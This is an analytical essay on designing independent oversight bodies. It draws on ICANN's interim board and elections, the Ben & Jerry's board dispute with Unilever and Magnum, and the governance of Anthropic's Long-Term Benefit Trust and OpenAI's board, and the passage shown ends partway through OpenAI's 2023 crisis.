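Revised bylaws (ICANN (2000)) let four of the nine interim directors stay until 2002, and the nine decided among themselves which four. The bylaws also required a study, with no preferred outcome, of whether users should have a membership at all. Voters would not be legal members, so they would not gain the rights that California law gives members of a nonprofit, such as the right to sue on its behalf.

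The law professor Michael Froomkin called the four directors "boardsquatters" (Olavsrud, 2000, *Four ICANN Directors Called "Boardsquatters"*). All nine interim directors had joined on the understanding that they would serve for at most two years. Froomkin rejected the argument that the four were needed for continuity, because enough experienced directors would remain without them. ICANN's president pointed to an observer's account, according to which the staff had proposed a shorter extension, but critics objected that the four seats would then stand empty and weaken users' share of the board. That explains the length of the extension, but the board could have avoided the problem by holding elections for all nine seats.

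Changing the bylaws took 13 of 19 votes, so any seven directors could block an amendment. The four missing seats would have given the elected directors nine votes instead of five, enough to protect their own seats if they voted together.

### The election of 2000

ICANN invited anyone with an email address and a verifiable postal address to register online. It then posted each applicant a code, which the applicant had to enter on the website before voting. ICANN expected at most about 20,000 people. Some 158,000 applied, according to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*, but fewer than half of them activated their membership, and 34,035 voted. Each of five regions elected one director. ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) gives the size of each electorate:

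| Region | Activated members | Votes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 315 | 130 | 41% |
| Asia and Pacific | 38,246 | 17,745 | 46% |
| Europe | 23,442 | 11,309 | 48% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,548 | 1,402 | 40% |
| North America | 10,632 | 3,449 | 32% |
| Total | 76,183 | 34,035 | 45% |

In Africa, 66 votes were enough for a majority. A vote there carried about 136 times the weight of one in Asia and the Pacific, but the regional seats also ensured that poorer regions were represented.

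A late rush of applicants, mainly from Asia, overwhelmed the server, and ICANN refused to extend the registration period. The letters with the codes used only the Latin alphabet, and many never arrived. On the first day of voting, a fault blocked access for about half the day. Later, 2,800 people got an error message when they tried to vote, though all but 115 eventually succeeded.

The Carter Center's observer was more worried about who had registered. One person could sign up several times with different email addresses, and somebody had apparently registered people in batches in Asia. A Japanese campaign group reported that a company and government agencies had solicited votes for a Japanese candidate. The observer found it virtually impossible to assess the integrity of the voters' list but still judged the election acceptable as an experiment. He was not fully independent, because he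 had sat on the committee that designed the election.

North Americans elected Karl Auerbach, a persistent critic of ICANN, and Europeans elected Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. For the first time, individual internet users had elected some of the directors. But only 34,035 people voted, out of hundreds of millions of internet users, so the winners could hardly claim to speak for all of them.

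### Why ICANN gave up elections in 2002

ICANN never held a second election of this kind. Its new president, Stuart Lynn, argued in ICANN's *President's Report* (February 2002) that electing directors from "a self-selected pool of unknown voters" was "fatally flawed". He thought governments had a better claim to represent the public than a few thousand volunteers did, and that arguments about elections had taken time and money ICANN needed for its technical work. Most national domain registries and the operators of the internet's central name servers had still not signed the agreements ICANN needed to do its job.

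Lynn was right that elections would not secure those agreements, but this did not show that ICANN had to abolish elections. The Carter Center had suggested practical fixes, including larger servers, more languages and an outside firm to manage registration, and ICANN had not tried them. Lynn also ran the organisation that some of the elected directors were criticising.

He wanted governments to choose five of fifteen trustees. A board committee rejected that idea in May 2002 but kept much of the rest of his plan, according to Mondaq's *ICANN Committee Refines Governance Reform Proposal*. The board then adopted the reform while the four interim directors who had extended their terms were still in office. From 2003, a nominating committee of delegates from ICANN's constituencies chose eight directors, and the supporting organisations chose six. The president held the remaining seat.

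Ordinary users got an advisory committee with no vote on decisions. In Internet News' *Directors Approve Lynn Reform*, the campaigner Jamie Love called its members "a volunteer focus group". Users later regained one board seat, which an organised community of user groups fills. ICANN now drew its authority mainly from the US government and the organisations that ran the system, whose cooperation it needed. Individual users could no longer put a critic on the board against the wishes of ICANN's established groups.

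### What replaced the US government in 2016

Until 1 October 2016, ICANN managed the internet's central address records under a US government contract. The government could in principle give the contract to someone else, so it was an outside check on ICANN's board. Other countries resented the arrangement, and when it ended, ICANN needed another way to hold its directors to account.

The replacement is the Empowered Community, which consists of ICANN's three supporting organisations and its advisory committees for governments and for users. Under the *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, as amended since 2016, the community can remove individual directors or recall the whole board except the president. It can also reject budgets and ordinary changes to the bylaws, and the most important changes need its approval. Before taking a seat, each director signs a resignation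 that takes effect if the community removes them.

These rules fix the main fault of 1998, because the board can no longer amend its obligations alone. The community can also enforce its rights in court, unlike the voters of 2000, who were not legal members. The community still uses its approval power. In July 2026, the Empowered Community Administration (2026) certified that four of the five groups had approved changes the board proposed in May.

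ICANN lost an outside check. The groups that can dismiss its directors also nominate many of them, or send delegates to the committee that nominates the others. A working group's draft, published by ICANN, shows that the designers wanted to stop any single group from using or blocking a power alone. That protects against one faction, but it would not help if all the groups had an interest in leaving the board alone.

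### Rules for leaving on time

An interim body should have a fixed end date, set in a part of the charter that its members cannot amend. ICANN had an end date and moved it, first within the rules and then by changing them. If an extension may be necessary, an outsider should have to approve it.

Barring interim members from standing for the permanent body gives them less reason to design a selection method that favours them. ICANN's two-year bar did not stop its directors from extending their existing terms, so a bar is weak without a firm end date for the interim terms. Postel's advisers on the transition had accepted a stricter arrangement. According to an announcement archived by RIPE (1998), they ruled themselves out as candidates, and their group was to dissolve when the new board first met.

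Under ICANN's present rules, by contrast, a community that recalls the board must name interim directors at the same time and replace them within 120 days, but the interim directors may then become regular directors. This seems reasonable, because the community chooses both groups and four months leaves little time to become entrenched. A founder should still bar interim members from the permanent body if they will serve for longer or will design the selection method.

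**Limited powers.** An interim ICANN board must now consult the community before making major decisions, except in an emergency or where the law requires it to act. An oversight body needs a different limit, because the company it oversees would benefit if it could not act for a year. Its interim members should have full power to inspect the company and enforce the rules, but very little power over their terms of office, pay or successors.

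The permanent members should vote on the interim rules within a few months, and any rule they do not confirm should lapse. Like the interim members, they have an interest in the rules and may keep whichever ones suit them. South Africa's two-stage process avoided this by having a court check the final constitution against principles agreed in advance. A founder could ask an outsider to check the rules on selection and removal in the same way.

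**The default if the deadline passes** determines who gains from delay. Under ICANN's original bylaws, the interim directors gained, because they kept their seats until successors arrived. Under the July 2000 version, the elected directors' terms would end on time even if nobody had replaced them. But leaving an oversight body's seats empty would benefit the company it oversees. It is better for a named outsider, such as a court or scientific academy, to fill the seats after a short grace period, so that neither side gains by waiting.

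### How staggered terms change a takeover

Once the permanent members take over, the founder has to decide whether their terms should end together. Suppose a hostile appointer gains the right to fill every vacancy on a nine-member board just before seats come up for renewal. If three seats come up each year, it doesn't get a majority until the second year, when it has filled six. If all nine terms end together, it can fill the whole board at once.

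That example assumes the worst timing for simultaneous terms. If all nine members have just started three-year terms, the appointer has to wait almost three years. When it gains control at a random moment, the average wait for a majority is 18 months under either system. What changes is the chance that a short period of control is enough:

| How long the hostile appointer keeps control | Chance of a majority, three seats renewed each year | Chance of a majority, all nine renewed every three years |
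|---|---|---|
| One year | 0% | 33% |
| 18 months | 50% | 50% |
| Two years | 100% | 67% |
| Three years | 100% | 100% |

Staggered terms therefore protect best against a brief takeover, such as one by a chief executive who soon leaves. They also let outsiders see the first three appointments and object before the next round. Early departures weaken this protection, because two extra resignations in the first year would let the appointer fill five seats.

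Staggered terms also make a bad founding group slower to replace. A better appointer's choices would not form a majority until the second round of appointments, and the last of the original members would not leave until the third. The interim members should therefore all give up their seats together, perhaps staying on for a few months as advisers without votes. Staggering can begin with the first permanent members, with some serving one year, some two and some three, as ICANN planned in 1998. These members should draw lots for the long terms, because a founder who assigned them could give them to friends.

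ICANN now fills five of its fifteen board seats each year, not counting the president's, and the community can recall all fifteen directors at once if waiting for their terms to end would do too much harm. A founder who copies this should require several independent groups to agree to a recall, because staggered terms would offer no protection if a hostile appointer could order one alone.

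## Protecting the body after its members are chosen

Staggered terms slow down a hostile appointer, but a company can weaken its overseers even if it can't appoint them. It can dismiss members, change the rules on who may serve, cut off their funding, withhold information from them or amend the charter. It can also break the rules if nobody has the right to sue. Former directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's accuse its owners of using nearly all these methods against a board whose independence a contract was supposed to protect.

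### What Unilever promised in 2000

Ben & Jerry's was known for its progressive campaigns. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to keep a separate board at the new subsidiary to guard its social mission. The *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), a court filing by one of the company's two founders, includes the full merger agreement.

The agreement gave the board eleven seats: seven for independent directors, two for people chosen by an outside firm, one for the chief executive and one for a Unilever appointee. Fried and Reiter, who use the company's later articles of incorporation, count nine independent directors. The first independent directors came from the existing board. Independent directors served one-year terms, but each year they named the candidates for their own seats, and Unilever had to elect those candidates. Unilever could remove an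 independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, approving an advertisement or licensing the name if a majority of directors reasonably thought this would damage the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations, chose the chief executive after consulting the board, and made the final decision on the annual business plan. The directors' seats were well protected, but they relied on Unilever's appointee to carry out their decisions.

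For about two decades the directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In 2008, for example, the directors objected to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and by their account Unilever kept it open.

### From a licence dispute to a board without independents

In July 2020 the board told managers to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. The company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, kept selling there. Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on where they live. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised, against the board's wishes, that the company would stay in Israel through a different arrangement.

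Several American states sold their Unilever investments in protest, and Zinger sued. In 2022 Unilever gave him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. According to Fortune (2022), the board voted 5 to 2 to sue Unilever, and Unilever's two appointees voted against. Unilever replied that it had the right to make the deal. The board and Unilever settled that December, and Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and make several charitable payments.

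The directors sued again in November 2024. They and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity that the company funds, allege in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that Unilever blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and criticising Donald Trump, and forced out a chief executive who had cooperated with the directors. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

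In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days, Magnum set a nine-year limit on service for Ben & Jerry's directors, applied it to those already in office, and required directors to sign a new code of conduct. The limit removed three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that by January 2026 six of the board's eight members had left and the remaining two had ties to Magnum or Unilever.

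Magnum says it removed nobody. According to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle*, the company says the directors had become ineligible, some because they had served too long and others, including Mittal, because of misconduct or policy breaches. In counterclaims filed in September 2026, Magnum alleged that Mittal had been abusive, appointed friends to the board, and steered about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called this an attempt to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinian rights and said Unilever executives had earlier denounced such allegations as slander, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

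No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the board needed an outsider who could investigate its chair. Instead, the company she was fighting in court decided that she had to leave.

The text of the 2000 agreement seems to favour the directors on eligibility. It bars "ineligible" directors, but that term covers only people who sat on the board in 2000 and obstructed or disparaged the takeover, and the agreement sets no limit on years of service. Magnum has a better argument about conduct, because the agreement required directors to follow Unilever's code of business conduct but set no consequence for refusing.

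### The ruling of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* quotes his finding that the board's powers "are limited and outlined exhaustively". He found that they did not include suing for the company. The directors had objected that this would leave only Unilever, or a chief executive it had appointed, able to sue Unilever on the company's behalf.

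Judge Castel let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules. They could also sue in their own right over missed payments under the 2022 settlement, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

A clause near the end of the 2000 agreement helps to explain this result. It lists who, apart from the companies that signed, can enforce each promise. Any director in office just before a breach can enforce the rules on appointment and removal. Two named people could enforce promises about jobs and wages, and Unilever had to pay their reasonable legal costs. But the clause lists nobody for the social mission, the brand or the yearly charitable payments, so only Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever owned, could go to court over the work the directors were there to do.

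Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokeswoman said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors have backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and free speech. They may turn out to be independent. But the challenge to the eligibility rules appears to be still undecided in December 2026, a year after Magnum adopted them, so the company will have run for a year without the former directors even if they win.

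### How each method works, and how to block it

A limit on removal fails if the company can get the same result in another way, such as by adding a qualification, refusing to re-elect a member or abolishing a seat. The charter should treat anything that ends a member's service early as removal, and apply new qualifications only to people appointed later. Ben & Jerry's one-year terms made its directors more vulnerable because Magnum could argue that it was declining to re-elect them rather than dismissing them. A single term of five or six years gives the company fewer chances to do this. If the company accuses a member of misconduct, an outside panel should hear both sides. The member should keep the seat until the panel decides, unless the panel orders a suspension.

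The company can also wait for seats to become empty. The directors allege that Magnum changed the quorum (the number of members who must be present) so that the board could meet without any independent director. A charter can prevent this by requiring a majority of independent members at every meeting and having an outsider fill seats that stay empty too long.

A company can apply pressure more quietly through funding. The merger agreement required contributions to the foundation of at least $1.1 million a year for ten years, adjusted for inflation and sales. After that, Unilever could stop if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable" to it. The foundation had received more than $68 million over 24 years, but it says its funding was cut in April 2025. In July 2026 it announced that it would suspend operations at the end of the year unless it won in court (Vermont Business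 Magazine, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*, 2026). Magnum told Harvey that it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (*Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026).

The foundation gives grants and does not oversee anyone, but a company could put the same pressure on an overseer's budget. The founder should put several years of funding into a separate trust at the start, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, and include enough for a long lawsuit. A formula should set each later payment, and the company should have no right to judge whether the overseers' work is acceptable.

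Overseers can't ask for a document they have never heard of, so a company that controls information can make them ineffective without refusing any request. Ben & Jerry's directors say that a Unilever executive told the chief executive to limit their access to managers, and that Unilever never gave them the report of an audit it had ordered into the foundation. A charter should let overseers search the company's records and speak to staff without permission, and require the company to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days. If a product needs the overseers' consent, the charter can also discourage the company from withholding information by barring the product's release until they confirm that they have received what they asked for.

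Amendment is hard to guard against because companies have several layers of rules. Nobody could change a clause of the merger agreement without the signature of the people entitled to enforce it. This protected the agreement's clauses, but Magnum put its new requirements into the bylaws, a lower set of rules. The charter should therefore override bylaws, codes of conduct and company policies, and bind any new owner and any related company to which the business moves its products.

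These protections are worth little without a right to sue. The overseers should be able to sue in their own name to enforce every clause, because a company will not sue itself. At least two outside institutions should have the same right, in case the company has already replaced the overseers with its friends.

### Should anyone be able to dismiss the overseers?

Fried and Reiter draw nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's, that its directors had too much protection. Pay can't keep such guardians in check, because a mission like benefiting society is too open-ended to reward. They call it "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the occupied territories, but the dispute ended with permanent sales there. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost more in market value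 than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Their other example is OpenAI, whose directors dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and soon had to take him back.

They argue that an override clause, such as the one that lets a large majority of Anthropic's stockholders end its trust, reduces this danger. Overseers who can lose their posts have a reason to avoid reckless decisions, and if they make one anyway, investors can limit the damage. An override could also help when overseers are incompetent or dishonest, since colleagues who chose one another may not act. Investors might also refuse to fund a company without an override, which would leave a choice between weaker oversight and none.

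The evidence for Fried and Reiter's argument is thin. They know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, and investors lacked an override in only two. Both of those had a crisis, but even if just 30% of such arrangements failed, there would be a 9% chance of seeing two failures out of two. Ben & Jerry's had also gone two decades without an open conflict. The financial harm is hard to attribute, since Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022 after news of its failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to this conflict or one of the others the paper covers.

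Another explanation for the defeat of the directors' mission is that Unilever overruled them, so sales continued. The directors say Unilever needed their consent, but a judge in a separate case brought by shareholders found that Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry out the boycott, according to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*. The Ben & Jerry's dispute is therefore weak evidence about overseers whom nobody can overrule. It better supports the narrower warning that overseers who announce a decision they can't enforce may end up worse off than if they had bargained.

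The main objection to an override is that it removes oversight when oversight matters most. Suppose that dismissing the overseers would cost investors $1 billion in lawsuits, bad publicity and lost staff. The investors would let the overseers block a product worth $200 million, but they would gain $4 billion by dismissing them over a product worth $5 billion. The overseers would therefore win only the smaller disputes, and the most profitable products may also be the most dangerous. Fried and Reiter concede that an override makes overseers more likely to do too little. The threat of dismissal can work even if nobody carries it out, because members who expect to be dismissed may not object. A company therefore can't show that its override is harmless by pointing out that investors have never used it.

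A founder can provide a way to remove bad overseers without giving the power of removal to people who profit from weak oversight. Investors could bring a complaint, and an outside panel could decide it on stated grounds, such as misconduct or persistent failure to do the job. Dismissal should remove the members but leave the body in place, and their successors should be chosen by the original method. The old members' decisions should stand until the new members have reviewed them. In the example, the investors could then no longer count on gaining $5 billion from a dismissal, because the new members might block the product too.

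If investors insist on holding the override themselves, the charter can require a very large majority to use it, exclude managers' votes, and delay the override for several months while the overseers keep their powers and publish their side of the dispute. These conditions make an override slower and more embarrassing, but determined investors can still use it. Overseers whom investors can dismiss immediately and without giving reasons are closer to advisers, and the company should describe them that way.

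### A checklist for the founding document

Outsiders can enforce a private charter only if the law gives them standing, meaning the right to bring a case. Usually the simplest way to give them standing is to have them sign the charter as parties, or to state in the charter that they may enforce particular clauses. A lawyer should confirm that a court where the company is registered would hear them. In the table, "outside guarantors" means at least two institutions that accept this role and do not depend on the company, such as a scientific academy and a consumer organisation. The overseers should also be able to enforce every clause.

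| Clause | What it should provide | Who outside the company can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | A list of acts that need the overseers' consent, and a ban on going ahead without it | Outside guarantors, by asking a court for an urgent order |
| Appointment | A named selector for each seat, a deadline, and a substitute if the selector misses it | The selector, the substitute or a candidate whom the company refuses to seat |
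| Removal | Stated grounds only, with any early end to a member's service counting as removal | An outside panel, with appeal to a court |
| Eligibility | Qualifications fixed before appointment, with no new ones for sitting members | The affected member or an outside guarantor |
| Quorum | A majority of independent members at every meeting | Outside guarantors, who can have a court cancel decisions made without one |
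| Money | Several years' funding in advance, then payments by formula, with a separate reserve for legal costs | The trustee who holds the money |
| Information | Direct access to records and staff, and deadlines for reporting incidents | A public regulator where one has the power, otherwise outside guarantors |
| Amendment | Consent of the overseers and an outside guarantor, including for bylaws and policies that affect the body | Any guarantor that has not consented |
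| Change of owner | The same duties for any buyer, successor or related company that takes over the work | Outside guarantors, before the sale closes if possible |
| Override | Stated grounds, a delay, and successors chosen by the original method | An outside panel, which must approve each use |
| Disputes | A fast hearing, with the existing members and rules staying in place until it ends | A court or an arbitrator whom the company did not choose alone |

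## How AI companies chose their own overseers

The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate body that chooses company directors. At Anthropic, this body can choose four of the seven directors, and at OpenAI it can choose all of them. No outsider had an accepted right to pick the first members of either body, so people inside the companies picked them. The five questions about a convener's control are who chose the first members, by what published rule, who can remove them, who pays, and who can change the rules. Neither company does well on all five, and their weak points differ.

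### How Anthropic found its first trustees

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' profits. Anthropic thought this legal structure was not enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. People whom AI might harm often have no contract with the company, so they can't bargain over the harm. In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special stock, Class T, that lets it elect some of the directors. Anthropic described the Trust as an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others.

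Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. They were:

- Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement

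At least two of Anthropic's first trustees had links to the people who chose them. Christiano had worked at OpenAI with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Robinson had been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that employed another of Anthropic's directors. Few people had thought much about the risks of advanced AI by then, so some overlap was probably unavoidable. But an outside nominating committee might have found qualified people whom the board didn't know.

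The board had no published rule to follow. It described the qualities it had looked for, such as "thoughtfulness, strong character", only when it announced the names, and almost any respectable candidate could meet that description. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the choice of five such people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

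### Who has served since

Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones after consulting the company. Matheny left in December 2023, and Christiano left in April 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute. The Trust then had three members until June 2025, when Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined. Bahl and Robinson have also left, so Shah is the only one of the first five left.

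In January 2026 the trustees added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. When Anthropic announced the appointment, Shah said the Trust needed people who understood AI's effect on the balance of power between nations. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July (Anthropic, 2026). Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. In October the trustees appointed Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, to one of two open seats (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The other was still empty when the company filed to sell shares to the public later that month.

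The trustees have therefore replaced almost everyone the company first chose, and the new trustees have weaker ties to the founders' old circle. None of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety research, as Christiano had. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The trustees might answer that their main job is to choose directors, and that a central banker and a manager of large scientific projects know a good deal about choosing people. That answer is fair as long as someone on the company's board can judge the technical risks.

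### Four seats out of seven

The Trust can remove the directors it elects. Its share of the board grew in stages, as time passed and the company raised money. Anthropic said it phased this in because a young company works best with few people to consult, and because the delay let it correct mistakes in the design before the stakes rose. It promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

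The first director chosen by the Trust, software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in May 2024. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joined a year later, and former White House official Chris Liddell joined in February 2026. On 14 April 2026, the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave their appointees four of the seven seats.

That majority lasted less than seven weeks, because Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left the board with three directors from the Trust and three others: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so management would have won if the board had split along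 these lines, even though the Trust had the right to a majority.

The trustees could have filled the seat at any time, and nothing suggests that the company stopped them. But the Trust, which was meant to have a majority by the time the stakes were high, went without one for months while the company prepared to sell shares to the public. A deadline, with a named outsider to fill the seat if the trustees missed it, would have prevented this. The same rule would help with vacancies among the trustees themselves.

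The Trust has few direct powers over the business. The company must give it advance notice of certain actions, including, according to loops, transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees would have to rely on their chosen directors to raise the matter, and replace them if they didn't.

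Trustees serve one-year terms, and a majority of the other trustees can remove a colleague by not re-electing them. This is safer than the one-year terms at Ben & Jerry's, where the owner did the electing. But a trustee who often disagrees with the others still needs their votes every year, and the company's right to be consulted lets it praise or criticise candidates in private. Single terms of five or six years would make dissent less risky.

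### What the trustees can earn

The strongest part of the Trust's design is that trustees don't profit directly when Anthropic does, because they own no Anthropic stock and the Trust's share pays nothing. But the Trust therefore can't fund itself from its share, and in 2023 Anthropic didn't promise it a budget or staff of its own. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, has a trust fund that Meta can't take back. Five part-time trustees without independent staff would depend heavily on what the company told them.

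Cuéllar's move showed another way a trustee can gain financially from the company. He was on the Trust when it chose Narasimhan, and within months he was working for the executives Narasimhan oversees. This doesn't show that he went easy on the company, and a global affairs job suits a former judge with foreign policy experience. But every trustee now knows that an executive job is a possible next step, and a trustee who hopes for one has a reason not to annoy management. Banning trustees from working for the company for two or three years after they leave the Trust would remove most of that temptation, though it would also put off some candidates.

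### Who can overrule the Trust

On 26 October 2026 the company published its plans for selling shares in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They divide its stock into five classes, and the word "votes" means something different in each:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
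| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders' single Class F share elects the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote.

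A majority of the founders decides how to use the Class F share, so while all seven remain, any four can decide a general vote. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company's filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Without the founders' votes, investors who wanted faster profits could fill three board seats and press for changes. Critics quoted by Kahn object that this arrangement and the Trust together leave public shareholders with little say. People who worry about safety object that the founders can still prevail in a dispute with the Trust.

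The founders can't overrule the Trust alone, but on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, they and the employees together can. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that the employees' stock would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Outside investors hold less than half of the general vote, so they can't win one against the founders.

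These terms differ from those of 2023, which the lawyers who designed the Trust described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees could amend the Trust together with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained its majority on the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent, and the supermajority needed grew over time. Anthropic justified this "failsafe" by saying that it could hardly expect to get such an unusual design right at the first attempt. Percentages that circulated before October 2026 describe that older failsafe, not the power that founders and employees now share.

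The change has made the Trust safer from outside investors, including any who buy shares to force a change of direction. It has done less to protect the Trust from the company's own people. Employees may care more about the mission than investors do, and some joined because of it, so founders who want to abandon it would find the need for their consent an obstacle. But most employees also gain when the company's shares rise, and the managers whom the Trust is supposed to check can hire and dismiss them. Employees who join a competitor lose their voting stock, according to documents attached to the filing and reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). In a dispute between the founders and the trustees, the employees would probably listen to the founders first, as OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023.

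The Trust, whose share has no expiry date, should become more influential once the founders have gone. After the founders' share lapses, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms. If the Trust's share ever passed to someone not committed to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

Until then, the founders have only partly answered the question of who oversees the overseers' choices. The Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from the rule that an independent committee must nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The Trust was meant to keep management at a distance, but its power has allowed a manager onto a committee that public companies usually reserve for outsiders.

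### Three years with unpublished rules

For its first three years the Trust worked under an agreement that outsiders couldn't read. In October 2026 the post by loops asked Anthropic to publish the Trust's rules. Later that month, on 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the Trust opaque and noted that its rules were undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic published them by attaching the trust agreement and the founders' agreement to its filing. American securities law requires companies to publish their important contracts when they sell shares to the public, so Anthropic probably published the agreements because of the share sale rather than the critics' requests.

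The offering closed on 20 November 2026, so the founders' and employees' powers are now in effect. Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion in total.

Outsiders can now check the Trust's rules, but they have less evidence about its conduct. The law doesn't require the trustees to publish their votes or reasons. Anthropic (2026) has begun an annual *Public Benefit Report*, in which closing commentary from the Trust takes up about two of the first eighteen pages. A separate report written and published by the trustees would be more convincing, particularly if it explained why they left a board seat empty and how they handled Cuéllar's departure.

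### How OpenAI's board lost a fight it had the power to win

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders chose its first directors. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. OpenAI designed this structure so that the board could put the nonprofit's mission, that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, ahead of profit.

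By November 2023 several directors had left OpenAI's board, and the remaining six reportedly could not agree on replacements. Three of the six worked for the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving almost no details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. He returned four days after his dismissal.

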